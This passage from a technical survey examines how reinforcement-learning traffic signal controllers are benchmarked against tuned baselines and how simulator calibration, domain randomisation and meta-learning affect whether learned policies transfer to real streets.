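Researchers can also run the controller's software without its hardware. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for the existing signals on a corridor, loading the field timing plans into a MaxTime emulator connected to VISSIM. But the learned controller sent its phase changes directly to the simulated lights, so it was subject only to the rules that the researchers had rebuilt for it, while the existing signals were subject to every rule in the field software.

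## Do learned controllers still win against well-tuned ordinary signals?

Researchers usually report a learned controller's success as a percentage, which takes two scores to calculate:

gain = (baseline cost − learned cost) / baseline cost

The percentage improvement compares the learned controller's delay or travel time with that of whichever ordinary controller the study uses as a baseline. Simulating identical cars and perfect sensors can make the learned controller's figure too low. Poor signal timing makes the baseline's figure too high, which inflates the percentage just as much, even if the simulated traffic is perfectly realistic.

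*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports that its policy gained 46.3% over a fixed-time plan and 34.4% over actuated control in a simulated day. All three controllers got nearly the same number of vehicles through. The 34.4% figure may overstate the advantage over actuated control on a street, which extends the green car by car, because the paper's "actuated" baseline calculates each green from the queue length with a formula. Kwesiga and colleagues note that many RL studies compare their policies only with fixed-time signals.

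### One policy against two plans

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two roads cross, with one lane each. The busy road carries 720 vehicles an hour and the quiet one 480, the saturation flow is 1,800, and each phase loses 5 seconds. A researcher gives both roads 30 seconds of effective green. An engineer using Webster's cycle formula for the same demand would keep the busy road's green at 30 seconds and cut the quiet road's to 20. Webster's delay formula, without its small correction, gives the delays for both plans. The learned policy's score is assumed.

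| Controller | Delay, busy road | Delay, quiet road | Average per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal greens, 30 s and 30 s | 51.7 s | 19.4 s | 38.8 s |
| Tuned greens, 30 s and 20 s | 20.5 s | 30.2 s | 24.4 s |
| Learned policy | – | – | 23.3 s |

The learned policy has 40% less delay than the equal plan but only 4.5% less than the tuned one. Taking ten seconds off one green achieves nearly all of the 40% reduction without learning. The equal plan does badly because it runs the busy road at 93% of capacity, where random arrivals cause long queues. The learned policy's advantage over the tuned plan is about one second per vehicle, which a small error in the simulated lost time could produce.

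### How baselines end up weak

Benchmarks often use fixed-time baselines that give every phase the same length. The 2024 journal version of *LibSignal* has two, one with 10-second phases and one with 30-second phases. On a single test junction in SUMO, average travel time was 471 seconds with 30-second phases, 113 under max pressure and 104 under the RL controller IDQN. IDQN therefore reduced travel time by 78% compared with the 30-second baseline, but by 8% compared with max pressure.

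In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) report an experiment similar to the worked example. They trained a Q-learning controller in their own macroscopic simulator, recorded the greens it settled on, about 20 seconds north–south and 17.5 east–west, and replayed them in SUMO. Average delay was 27.5 seconds, against 135.9 with equal 30-second greens. This was a successful transfer between simulators, as Su and Deng say, but they had in effect transferred a fixed-time plan, and an engineer with the traffic counts could probably have found a similar one. The size of the gain is also doubtful, because the fixed-time controller's delay was only 8.1 seconds in another of their SUMO tests, apparently at the same junction.

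Max pressure can also be a weak baseline if its minimum green is too short. When Su and Deng included the time a queue needs to start moving, each phase change used up 7 seconds, so a controller that changed phase after every 5-second green would have traffic moving only 42% of the time. Max pressure averaged 40.7 seconds of delay with a 5-second minimum green and 0.5 seconds with a 15-second minimum.

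Their main comparison with RL leaves out start-up loss but keeps the 5-second minimum. In that comparison, max pressure had 1.09 seconds of delay, and the two learned controllers had 0.08 and 0.00. When the minimum was 15 seconds, still without start-up loss, max pressure also had 0.00, so the learned controllers no longer had a lead on delay.

Actuated control is just as easy to set badly. If the signal is set to wait too long for another car, the green stays on for stragglers, and if the maximum green is too short, the signal behaves like a fixed plan at rush hour. The actuated controller in Rodrigues and Azevedo's tests, described earlier, used the simulator's default settings.

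### Rankings that change with the network and the simulator

*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) noted that previous learning methods had not beaten max pressure. In 2021, Ault and Sharon released RESCO, a set of shared SUMO tests for learned controllers, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*. RESCO includes a fixed-time plan specific to each junction, a greedy rule that serves the phase with the most vehicles, and max pressure.

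Ault and Sharon first checked that they could reproduce published results on artificial grids. MPLight beat max pressure by 11%, close to the 13% in its original paper. FMA2C, which places managing agents over groups of signals, had 44% less delay than IDQN on a grid of avenues and side streets. They then ran the same controllers on six networks taken from city models of Cologne and Ingolstadt, and IDQN had less delay than FMA2C on all six. On a Cologne corridor, MPLight's delay was 84 seconds and IDQN's was 24. They suspect that MPLight performs poorly on irregular networks because all its signals share one set of learned settings.

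*LibSignal* uses a different simulator with the same network. The table gives average travel time in seconds at one junction in Cologne. PressLight is an RL controller trained to keep pressure low, and IPPO learns a policy for each signal instead of choosing actions by Q-values.

| Controller | CityFlow | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, 30 s per phase | 167 | 176 |
| Max pressure | 63 | 55 |
| IDQN | 58 | 62 |
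| PressLight | 58 | 62 |
| MPLight | 60 | 85 |
| IPPO | 51 | 58 |

All four learned controllers beat max pressure in CityFlow but lose to it in SUMO, so a paper that used only CityFlow would report a win for learning at this junction. Scores also changed between versions of the work, even within the same simulator. In the 2022 preprint of *LibSignal*, IDQN beat max pressure in SUMO as well, and IPPO's travel time there was 1,134 seconds instead of 58.

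Simulator settings also change the baseline's score. On the Hangzhou network, before calibration, the fixed-time plan averaged 689 seconds in CityFlow and 301 in SUMO. Max pressure therefore led it by 47% in CityFlow and 15% in SUMO. After *LibSignal* matched the two simulators more closely, for example by switching off rerouting in SUMO, the leads were 42% and 39%.

Su and Deng found the same instability in 2026 when they ranked five non-learning controllers on street networks from six cities. Kendall's τ between the cities' rankings averaged 0.12, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Max pressure came first in four cities. In Shanghai the winner was a coordinated "green wave", and in San Francisco it was a rule that extends the green for approaching vehicles. On a 16-junction grid, two RL algorithms ranked in opposite orders in Su and Deng's simulator and in SUMO,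 although the observations and rewards also differed.

No single ordinary controller is therefore a safe baseline everywhere. A study needs several, each tuned to the network and demand it tests.

### Commercial controllers

Few RL papers test against the adaptive systems that cities buy, partly because vendors keep their workings proprietary. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton, 2021) is an exception. The researchers used VISSIM to compare RL with MOVA, a British system for isolated junctions that uses two loops per lane to judge whether extending the green is worthwhile. They also compared it with their own version of SURTRAC, which they wrote from its published description.

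At a simple crossroads with two phases and no turning, total delay over an hour was 143,661 vehicle-seconds with the cyclic controller, 27,188 with MOVA and 29,008 with SURTRAC. The three learned controllers ranged from 21,287 to 28,304. The best had 85% less delay than the cyclic controller and 22% less than MOVA, while the worst had slightly more than MOVA. With about 2,120 vehicles, the best learned controller saved less than 3 seconds per vehicle compared with MOVA.

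The gap between the learned controllers and MOVA was much wider at a junction with three lanes on every approach. Two learned controllers that could give green to one approach at a time had 48% and 40% less delay than MOVA. In a reworked version of the junction with eight phases, they had 56% and 57% less.

Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues acknowledge that their MOVA configuration worked but was not fine-tuned, although MOVA has many settings that a traffic engineer is supposed to adjust for the site. They didn't fine-tune their own networks either. The learned controllers also received the length of every queue, while MOVA relied on loop detectors, some of which became saturated at the busiest moments, so part of the lead at the complex junction may come from better information. The complex tests did not include SURTRAC.

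### The Toronto simulation

A city's existing plan is a harder baseline than equal phases, and it is the one a learned controller would replace. *Multi-Hop Upstream Anticipatory Traffic Signal Control With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models 12 signals around Sheppard Avenue and Highway 404 in Toronto, using the simulator AIMSUN. The simulation covers 7:30 to 10:00 a.m. with cars, trucks and scheduled buses, and its demand matches the city's turning counts well (R² of 0.91). The baseline copies the city's semi-actuated, dual-ring plan. Learned controllers ran the four most congested signals, and the city's plan ran the other eight.

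The learned controllers differed mainly in how far upstream they observed queues. A controller with no extra segments counts only the queues on the roads into its own junction. The others also count queues one, two or three road segments further back, weighted by the share of drivers likely to reach that junction. Total time spent includes waiting outside the network.

| Control of the four signals | Total time spent | Against the city's plan |
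|---|---|---|
| City's plan | 2,303 hours | – |
| PressLight | 8,116 hours | 252% more |
| No extra segments | 4,383 hours | 90% more |
| One segment | 3,214 hours | 40% more |
| Two segments | 2,170 hours | 6% less |
| Three segments | 1,878 hours | 18% less |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports the best result, a travel-time saving of "up to 19 percent." Across the model's roughly 27,400 trips, that is about 56 seconds saved on an average trip of five minutes. Three of the five learned controllers did far worse than the city's existing signal plan. One of them, PressLight, had beaten a pre-timed plan on the small artificial networks in the same study, but in the Toronto model its travel times were three and a half times as long as those under the city's plan.

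The improvement grows steadily as the controller observes more of the network, so it doesn't look like a lucky pick among variants. But Li and colleagues did not test max pressure in Toronto, or the city's plan retimed for the simulated morning. The 18% is therefore the gain over the current plan, and some unknown part of it might come from retiming alone.

### Reporting choices that flatter

RESCO's table of scores gives each controller's best training episode, averaged over five runs. On the Ingolstadt region, MPLight's score is 78 seconds of delay, from episode 64, but its delay had risen to over 200 seconds by the end of training. Ault and Sharon point this out. IPPO leads on four of the six networks when controllers are ranked by their best episode, but IDQN leads on five when they are ranked by their last ten episodes.

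Choosing the best episode is reasonable if the researcher then tests that policy on fresh traffic. If the researcher instead publishes the score used to choose it, that score is subject to the simulation optimisation bias described earlier. Al Rafi and colleagues deliberately report the top five checkpoints because they are measuring a loss, and a generous selection rule makes their estimate of it cautious. In a paper that claims a gain, the same rule would overstate the gain.

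Results also vary a great deal between training runs. One algorithm in Su and Deng's simulator failed to learn in two of five runs. If 40% of runs fail, a study with one run has a 60% chance of seeing no failures, and a study with three runs still has a 22% chance. Testing one trained policy ten times doesn't reveal this variation, because it only measures how much the traffic varies.

Average travel time, the main result usually reported, can improve while some drivers do much worse. Suppose 1,140 drivers on a main road each save 10 seconds and 60 on a side road each lose two minutes. The average falls by 3.5 seconds. In Toronto, the best learned controller cleared the highway's off-ramp but lengthened the queues on the road from a shopping mall and on one westbound approach. Li and colleagues judge this a good trade, and by total time it is. A city would want to see the figures for each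 approach and the longest waits before agreeing.

Average travel time can also miss vehicles that never finish their trips. In the journal version of *LibSignal*, a controller called MAPG had an average travel time of 118 seconds on the test junction in SUMO, close to max pressure's 113. But it got 1,413 vehicles through in the hour, compared with 1,966 for max pressure. The library's delay figures can mislead too. The delay formula can only give values between 0 and 1, but the table lists 5.36 for max pressure and 0.55 for IDQN, so the two were probably on different scales. Comparing them directly would suggest that IDQN cut delay by 90% relative to max pressure, when it cut travel time by 8%.

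### Gains that survive tuning

Some learned controllers still outperform well-tuned signals, as Kwesiga and colleagues' did against optimised actuated control. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, trained controllers in a calibrated model of a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida. Corridor delay was 4.9% to 19.9% lower than under actuated control, depending on the time of day. These gains are well below the 40% to 80% that comparisons with equal-phase signals can show, but a 10% cut in delay on a busy corridor is still worthwhile.

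The advantage of learned controllers depends on traffic volume. Li and colleagues also tested their method on small artificial roads against a fixed plan timed with Webster's method. On the two-junction road, the best learned controller cut total time by 4% in light traffic, 33% when the road was slightly over capacity and 18% when it was far over capacity. On the three-junction road, the cuts were 11%, 37% and 16%. Light traffic leaves little delay to remove, and on a badly overloaded road no controller has enough green time.

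Changing demand also favours adaptive controllers. Li and colleagues used traffic that surges and stops on the three-junction road because a fixed plan can handle a constant flow. That is a fair test for streets where traffic behaves this way, but a road that goes from 1,800 vehicles an hour to none is an extreme case. Junctions with many possible phases, like the larger one in the MOVA tests, also seem to leave more room for learning than a plain crossroads.

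Defenders of learned controllers can add that tuned plans become outdated. Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues cite 1986 work on how fixed plans deteriorate as demand changes, and many cities rarely retime their signals. Where the existing plan is old, the larger percentages may accurately predict the improvement drivers would notice. But the city could get some of that improvement by paying an engineer to retime the signals, and a policy trained on this year's traffic will also become outdated unless someone retrains it.

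## Can a more realistic or more varied simulator close the gap?

A well-tuned baseline corrects one side of the comparison, but the learned controller's results still depend on the simulated traffic it trained in. Researchers have tried to improve that traffic by fitting the simulator to a particular street, or by varying its settings so widely during training that the street's conditions probably fall within the range.

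### Fitting a simulator to a junction

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's settings until its traffic matches measurements from a road. At a signalised junction, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Count the vehicles on each approach, by turning direction and in short intervals. Record speeds between junctions, and time the headways between vehicles as queues discharge.
2. Enter what needs no estimating, such as lane lengths, stop lines, the existing signal plan and the share of trucks.
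3. Estimate the demand from the counts.
4. Search for driver settings that reproduce the measured speeds and headways.
5. Run the model for days that played no part in the fitting, and compare the results with what happened on those days.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a minimisation:

μ* = the μ that minimises f(O, Õ(μ))

Here μ is a full set of simulator settings, O is the measurements, Õ(μ) is the same quantities simulated with those settings, and f measures the mismatch, for example as the typical error in the counts.

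Building and calibrating a realistic simulator takes a lot of labour. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026), which studies highways and not signals, cites an estimate of 180 to 4,500 working hours to collect the data for one motorway model, build it and calibrate it. The upper figure is more than two years' work for one person. Automatic search could shorten this, but Hickert and colleagues argue that researchers still do much of the work by hand and rarely report it. Someone has to choose which settings to search, over what range, and how to fill the empty road before the measurements start. The time step also matters, because in SUMO the interval at which drivers can react defaults to the time step. A modeller who shortens the step to get smoother motion therefore also gives every driver faster reactions.

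The choice of test days in step 5 also matters. Hickert and colleagues' largest data set covers ten weekday mornings on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Two of those mornings had crashes, and two others fell on Thanksgiving and the day after. For a model fitted to one ordinary Monday, the next ordinary Monday is a much easier test than any of those four days.

### Different settings, same counts

The lane in the earlier example, with 36 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle and a demand of 648 vehicles an hour, has a capacity of 680 vehicles an hour if its saturation flow is 1,700 and 920 if it is 2,300. In both cases 648 vehicles enter and leave each hour, so a model with either value fits the counts perfectly. But Webster's formula, again without its correction, gives about 80 seconds of delay in the first case and 27 in the second. When demand exceeds capacity, a detector at the stop line counts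 only the vehicles the signal lets through, so its counts give the lane's capacity but not the demand.

Measuring discharge headways helps, but several combinations of driver settings can produce the same headway. SUMO's default cars, with a τ of 1.0 second and 7.5 metres of road each, have a headway of 1.56 seconds at 13.39 metres per second. Cars with a τ of 1.2 seconds and 4.8 metres of road each have this headway too. Twenty default cars form a 150-metre queue, while twenty of the others form a 96-metre queue, so on a 120-metre road only the default cars would block the previous junction.

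Errors in demand and in driver settings can also hide each other. Hickert and colleagues point out that if a simulated road has too little congestion, it may not be clear whether the driver settings or the demand need adjusting. They tested this kind of fitting on a simulated 1.3-kilometre road with an on-ramp, using eight minutes of traffic and 400 vehicles. Because the "measurements" also came from a simulation, the simulator was capable of matching them with the right settings.

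| Fitting method | Count error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default drivers, only demand fitted | 5.1 | 40% |
| Bayesian fit of car-following settings | 5.9 | 33% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.4 | 10% |
| Search by random perturbation | 3.6 | 18% |
| Search over driving and lane-changing settings | 3.7 | 5% |

The last two methods are effectively tied on counts, since the difference between them is smaller than the spread between runs, but one has more than three times the speed error of the other. A modeller who checked only the counts could not tell which was better. The fit got worse on larger and longer highway simulations, and Hickert and colleagues judge that none of the methods could reproduce stop-and-go waves well enough for practical use. The percentages may not carry over to city streets, which have more routes and queues that restart at every signal.

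Even when a modeller has the path of every vehicle, the type of traffic recorded limits what a fit can recover. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) reports that in the Intelligent Driver Model, a higher desired speed and a longer following time partly compensate for each other. Recordings of congested traffic also can't determine a driver's desired speed, because nobody in them reaches it. *Identifiability of car-following dynamic* (2021) analyses mathematically whether speeds and spacings could determine a model's parameters even in principle. Rush-hour recordings at a signal would show plenty of stopping and starting but few drivers on an open road, so they would be poorly suited to estimating free-flow speed.

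### When the signal plan changes

Engineers normally calibrate a model while the existing signal plan is running. Suppose that plan always gives a lane 30 seconds of green, and 14 vehicles cross during each green when the queue is long. Two explanations fit that count equally well.

| | Saturation flow | Lost at start and end | Vehicles in 30 s | Vehicles in 10 s | Vehicles in 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
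| Model A | 1,800 an hour | 2 s | 14 | 4.0 | 29 |
| Model B | 2,016 an hour | 5 s | 14 | 2.8 | 31 |

As long as the green stays at 30 seconds, vehicle counts can't distinguish the two models. A policy trained in model A will learn that short greens lose little capacity, because each 10-second green serves four vehicles. If the street behaves like model B, each one serves 30% fewer. Calibration has matched the old plan exactly but left an error at the shorter greens an adaptive controller would use. Timing each vehicle in the queue would reveal the difference, since the first few headways contain most of the start-up loss. Data from an actuated signal would also help, because its greens already vary in length.

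Fitted driving settings may stop matching real traffic even if the signal plan stays the same. *CBLab* (2022), which presents a set of tools for training traffic controllers, describes a test with an hour of GPS data from two roads in Shenzhen, where the traffic changed after 20 and 40 minutes. Settings fitted to the first 20 minutes no longer matched the data after each change, probably because they reflected something particular to that period.

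A modeller also cannot check the new plan against old recordings. Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* that a recording contains only one course of events, with no alternative future to compare a simulation with. It cannot show, for example, what the same drivers would have done if the light had changed ten seconds earlier.

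### Measured and default inputs in Kuwait

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Yousef Alsaqabi states which inputs he took from a real junction and which he left at simulator defaults. Few papers do this so openly. The junction is on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, where a road with four lanes in each direction crosses one with two.

| Input | Where it came from |
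|---|---|
| Hourly traffic volume | Sensors under the road at the junction |
| Layout and lane connections | OpenStreetMap, a public map |
| Turning shares | Part of the demand set-up, with no check against turning counts |
| Saturation flow and discharge headways | SUMO defaults |
| Vehicles and drivers | Identical passenger cars |
| Obedience to signals | Complete |

The measured inputs determine how many vehicles arrive and what the junction looks like, but everything that determines how fast a queue clears is left at a default value. Alsaqabi offers the 15% demand test described earlier, and a test on weekends after training on weekdays, as indirect evidence that the policy would transfer to a street. Both tests change only the demand, but the first also bears on lower saturation flow. How busy a lane is depends on demand divided by capacity, so 15% more demand has about the same effect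 as a saturation flow 13% lower on every lane. The policy's average delay rose only from 27 seconds to 29 in that test, so a modest, uniform error in saturation flow probably wouldn't ruin its performance.

The test is less informative about an error on one approach, such as a road with many trucks, or about an error in lost time. Alsaqabi's policy can't exploit an error in lost time very far, because it follows a fixed phase order and each green lasts at least 15 seconds. His results vary by less than 0.5% across five random seeds, but this spread measures how much the simulated traffic varies. Every seed uses the same default drivers, so the spread doesn't show how far they differ from real ones. Settling this would require measuring queues, delays and discharge rates at the junction itself, and the traffic authority controls the access needed to do that.

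Hickert and colleagues' first row also combines demand fitted to counts with default driver settings, so it is a rough warning about this mix of inputs. Its count error was about 40% larger than the best method's, but its speed error was more than seven times the smallest.

### Learning the drivers from recordings

Researchers can use a neural network trained on recorded vehicle paths, instead of a car-following formula, to control how each simulated driver moves. The simplest approach, behaviour cloning, trains the network to copy what drivers did in each recorded situation. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), errors in this approach compound. A small mistake puts a simulated car slightly outside the recorded situations, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

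Adversarial imitation counters this by training a second network to distinguish simulated from real driving, while the first learns to produce driving that the second classifies as real. In an early application to highways, this gave more realistic car-following than cloning, especially over long runs. *Learning to Simulate on Sparse Trajectory Data* (2021) combines adversarial imitation with a method for filling the gaps between widely spaced position reports. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers drivers' goals instead of copying their movements. One version recovers goals that still apply when the environment's dynamics change, which would be useful for testing signal plans that no recorded driver faced.

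Zang, Turkcan and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Traffic Simulation for an Intersection in a Metropolis*, trained such models on long-term tracking data from a city junction. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second on a powerful graphics processor. If each frame covered a tenth of a second, an hour of traffic would take half an hour to simulate, and 300 one-hour training episodes would take more than six days.

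Ranjan and colleagues report the best-documented result. Their simulator, Enactor, controls every vehicle at a junction for 4,000 seconds. They compared it with IntTrajSim, an earlier learned simulator, and with SUMO, which generated the training data. In the table, a near-collision means two vehicles on course to hit each other within a second.

| Driver model | Mean travel time | Red-light violations | Near-collisions |
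|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO (the traffic to be copied) | 28.2 s | 0 | 32 |
| IntTrajSim, with a stop-line correction | 23.9 s | 169 | 378 |
| Enactor, without the leader's position | 27.2 s | 199 | 577 |
| Enactor | 28.8 s | 5 | 366 |

The version in the third row lacked one input, the position of the rear bumper of the car ahead. It came within a second of the right travel time, but its drivers ran 199 red lights among about 1,000 vehicles. If a signal controller trained in this traffic, part of each queue would clear by running red lights. Adding the missing input almost eliminated the violations, but near-collisions remained more than ten times as common as in SUMO.

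Ranjan and colleagues trained Enactor under a single fixed-time signal plan, so these figures don't show how its drivers would respond to a learned controller. At a second junction layout, its vehicles also seemed to accelerate too slowly after the light turned green, which is an error in lost time. In another test, they trained Enactor on 54 minutes of real camera data and tested it on the next six. It predicted positions up to ten seconds ahead better than a rule that assumes constant velocity, but that rule is easy to beat where vehicles brake and turn.

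### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation that is updated with incoming data to match a particular place. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization* (2025) proposes a way to do this for a SUMO model of Brussels. The method calibrates each part of the network separately, which brings the process close to real time. It needs only traffic counts, so it is easy to apply elsewhere, but it can't resolve the ambiguity described above between busy roads and slow drivers. *Automatic Calibration of Mesoscopic Traffic Simulation Using Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2025) goes further for the City of Birmingham by fitting demand and road capacity together. It uses recorded journeys from a small share of vehicles, which provide information about routes as well as volumes.

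*Digital Twins for Intelligent Intersections* (2025), a literature review, describes policies that trained in digital twins and adapted to lane closures and incidents. It still lists robust training, safety and fairness as conditions for using them on streets. Al Rafi and colleagues note that teams build these detailed systems for one site and test them as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether the calibration, the real demand or the realistic signal rules account for the results. A digital twin can also reproduce past traffic very accurately under the signal plan then in use, but may be less accurate once a learned controller changes that plan.

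### Varying the settings instead

Researchers in robotics, as Müller and Sabatelli note, broadly agree that realism alone can't close the gap, because no simulator is perfect. Domain randomisation accepts this and trains the policy in many imperfect simulators at once. At the start of each episode, the program draws a new set of settings μ from a distribution M, and the policy that counts as best is

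π* = the π that maximises E over μ from M of [ E of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) under π and μ ]

The inner average is the ordinary discounted return in one simulated world. The outer average covers all the worlds the program might draw. If the street resembles one of these worlds, the policy has already learned to handle it and needs no further training.

A wider range makes that more likely and also makes the policy more cautious. Suppose two phases each carry 630 vehicles an hour in one lane, with a saturation flow of 1,800, and nobody knows the lost time. The table gives Webster's delay per vehicle for three cycle lengths, each nearly optimal for one value of the lost time.

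| Cycle | 3 s lost per phase | 5 s lost per phase | 7 s lost per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 s | 21 s | 34 s | Almost at capacity, very long queues |
| 67 s | 23 s | 28 s | 38 s |
| 87 s | 26 s | 29 s | 35 s |

If training covers only 3 to 5 seconds of lost time, a cycle of about 67 seconds is a sensible compromise. If it also includes 7 seconds, longer cycles become more attractive because the short one fails so badly there. An 87-second cycle protects against that failure, but on a street where the lost time is 3 seconds, it delays each driver about 5 seconds more than necessary.

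How often each condition appears in training matters as well as the range of conditions. If 7 seconds of lost time comes up in only one episode in a hundred, training does little to prepare the policy for it, because the objective is an average. Training on deliberately hard cases, as Pei and colleagues did with demand, gives such conditions more weight and makes the policy even more cautious.

How much performance a controller loses by being cautious depends on what it observes. If it can infer the current setting from its readings, it can adapt instead of compromising. Demand is largely visible in the queues, which may be why training on varied demand reduces performance so little. Kwesiga and colleagues compared two models on a pattern that both had trained on. The model trained on three patterns cut delay for westbound left turns by 18.5% compared with actuated control, and the model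 trained on that pattern alone cut it by 23.1%. For southbound left turns the cuts were 23.4% and 29.7%, and on the cross street's straight movements the model trained on three patterns did slightly better. Lost time is harder to observe. A controller with a record of how quickly the last few queues cleared could estimate it, but one that observes only the current queue has to compromise.

### Training a policy to adapt

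Meta-learning tries to avoid that compromise. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) looks for a policy that may be mediocre everywhere but improves quickly after a little practice in a new place. It has two nested updates. The inner one takes the policy's settings θ and adjusts them for one simulated world i:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the loss in that world, which is high when the policy does badly. The gradient ∇Lᵢ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step away from it. The outer update then chooses the starting point whose adjusted versions do best across all N worlds:

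θ* = the θ that minimises L₁(θ₁′) + L₂(θ₂′) + … + L_N(θ_N′)

Suppose θ is a single number, the length of a green. The best value is 20 seconds in one world and 40 in another, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. A policy trained on both worlds that cannot tell them apart would settle on 30 and stay there. MAML would also start at 30, but with α at 0.25, one inner step moves the green to 25 in the first world and 35 in the second, which halves the distance from the best value. On a street, that step would require data from real traffic, so drivers would be affected while the signal adapted.

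### The Lemgo experiment

Müller and Sabatelli published the first study of both remedies for signal control in 2023. They trained their policies in LemgoRL, the SUMO model of a German junction with realistic signal rules, and tested them in VISSIM on a separately built model of the same junction. All the policies used PPO, a common RL algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, and the plain and randomised policies were each trained for 10,000 simulated hours.

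In randomised training, each episode used one of two car-following models and new values for reaction time, standstill gap, acceleration, speed and driver imperfection. Traffic volume varied from 85% to 118% of normal. The sensors missed up to 6% of vehicles, mistook up to 6% of moving vehicles for queueing ones, and sometimes under-reported how long a vehicle had waited.

The VISSIM model also used a third car-following model, which none of the policies had encountered, and its layout came from satellite images, while the SUMO layout came from OpenStreetMap. Müller and Sabatelli tested each policy for five simulated hours under each of three sensor-noise settings withheld from training. The table averages all 15 runs.

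| Training | Queue | Vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.7 m | 206 s | 3.5 s |
| Randomised | 10.0 m | 137 s | 3.4 s |
| MAML | 9.4 m | 98 s | 4.9 s |
| MAML with practice in VISSIM | 9.5 m | 101 s | 4.7 s |

Randomisation cut the queue by 27% and the vehicle wait by 34% compared with plain training, and pedestrians waited about as long as before. It reduced both vehicle measures under all three noise settings. MAML cut the vehicle wait by 52% but raised the pedestrian wait by 42%. The vehicle figure appears to use the longest wait in each lane, so the typical driver waited much less than that figure. A 14-metre queue, about two cars, combined with a longest wait of over three minutes suggests that the plain policy was neglecting a few drivers in the unfamiliar simulator. Pedestrians waited an extra 1.4 seconds on average, but if that average includes crossings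 where nobody was waiting, the people who did wait were delayed by more.

MAML's advantage didn't come from adapting, since five practice episodes in VISSIM made its average result slightly worse. Practice improved results under two noise settings and worsened them under the third. Müller and Sabatelli suspect the reward was to blame, because during practice it came from the same noisy sensors the controller used. MAML was also hard to train, and failed entirely until they cut the episodes from an hour to half an hour. MAML may have done better because its policy balanced cars and pedestrians differently, in a way that happened to earn a higher reward.

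### How far the result goes

This experiment tested the policy in another simulator, VISSIM. Müller and Sabatelli argue that VISSIM is among the most realistic simulators, so a policy that transfers to it would very likely do as well in reality. But they used VISSIM's default driver settings without calibrating them to Lemgo. The test shows that a policy can cope with a change of simulator, which is a necessary step but much easier than transferring to a real street.

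Nobody trained a policy in VISSIM for comparison either, because the program was too slow and too hard to run in parallel, so we can't tell how much of the gap randomisation closed. It recovered about 91% of the loss if a policy trained in VISSIM would have reached a vehicle wait of 130 seconds, but 48% if that policy would have reached 60. The comparison also leaves out fixed-time and actuated control, so even the best policy might have performed worse than an ordinary signal in the same model.

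Most of the test conditions were within the training range. The test used the normal traffic volume, almost exactly in the middle of the 85% to 118% used in training. The noise values were new to the randomised policies but came from ranges they had trained on, while the plain policy had trained without noise. Some of the 34% may therefore come from training with imperfect sensors rather than with varied drivers. The experiment can't separate the two because Müller and Sabatelli didn't remove one kind of variation at a time. They also don't report how much results varied between separately trained policies, although two of five training runs got stuck in their earlier work at the same junction. The new car-following model and the new layout are the strongest parts of the test, since randomisation hadn't prepared the policy for either.

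### Which settings deserve the variation

Müller and Sabatelli leave open which settings researchers should randomise. The headway formula partly answers this for their settings, at the 13.39 metres per second used earlier.

| Setting | Training range | Effect on headway across the range |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time τ | 1.0–1.2 s | 0.20 s |
| Standstill gap | 1.5–4.0 m | 0.19 s |
| Car length | 4.7–5.0 m | 0.02 s |

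Varying car length by 30 centimetres had almost no effect. Trucks, buses and motorcycles had their own ranges, so the fleet was more varied than this row suggests, but varying the share of trucks would have made more sense. Together, the three ranges give saturation flows from about 1,920 to 2,460 vehicles an hour. Al Rafi and colleagues' light-load drivers, at 1,750, fall outside these ranges. So do their snow drivers, whose acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared is more than nine standard deviations below the average for cars in Müller and Sabatelli's training.

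Later studies have mostly varied one kind of condition at a time. Al Rafi and colleagues randomised car-following settings in one experiment, sensor faults in another, and the table of permitted phase changes in a third. A policy trained on many such tables may cope with whichever one a city uses. When driving behaviour changed, randomising the car-following settings recovered about as much performance as estimating them. In the Taoyuan study, Huang and colleagues varied turning shares but not traffic volume.

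A setting is worth randomising if it changes the best timing and remains uncertain after measurement. The position of a stop line changes the timing but can be measured on a site visit. Lost time, the share of trucks and behaviour in bad weather are harder to estimate from a few days of counts. Bayesian calibration gives a range of plausible values for each setting, which is a better basis for M than a guess, although the Bayesian method in Hickert and colleagues' test fitted the traffic poorly.

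Real conditions also change several settings at once. In heavy rain, drivers leave longer gaps, accelerate more gently and drive more slowly, and cameras miss more vehicles. If a program draws these four settings independently, all four land in their worst tenth about once in 10,000 episodes, which is how long Müller and Sabatelli trained. Drawing the weather first and then choosing settings to match would produce rainy days as often as the city has them.

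## Can data from the street correct the simulator?

Calibration and randomisation both set simulated drivers' behaviour before training starts. Researchers can instead train in a simulator they know is inaccurate and use data from the street to correct it during training. The most developed method for this in signal control is grounded action transformation (GAT), which changes the signal's actions in the simulator but not how the simulated drivers behave.

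### A shorter green in place of rain

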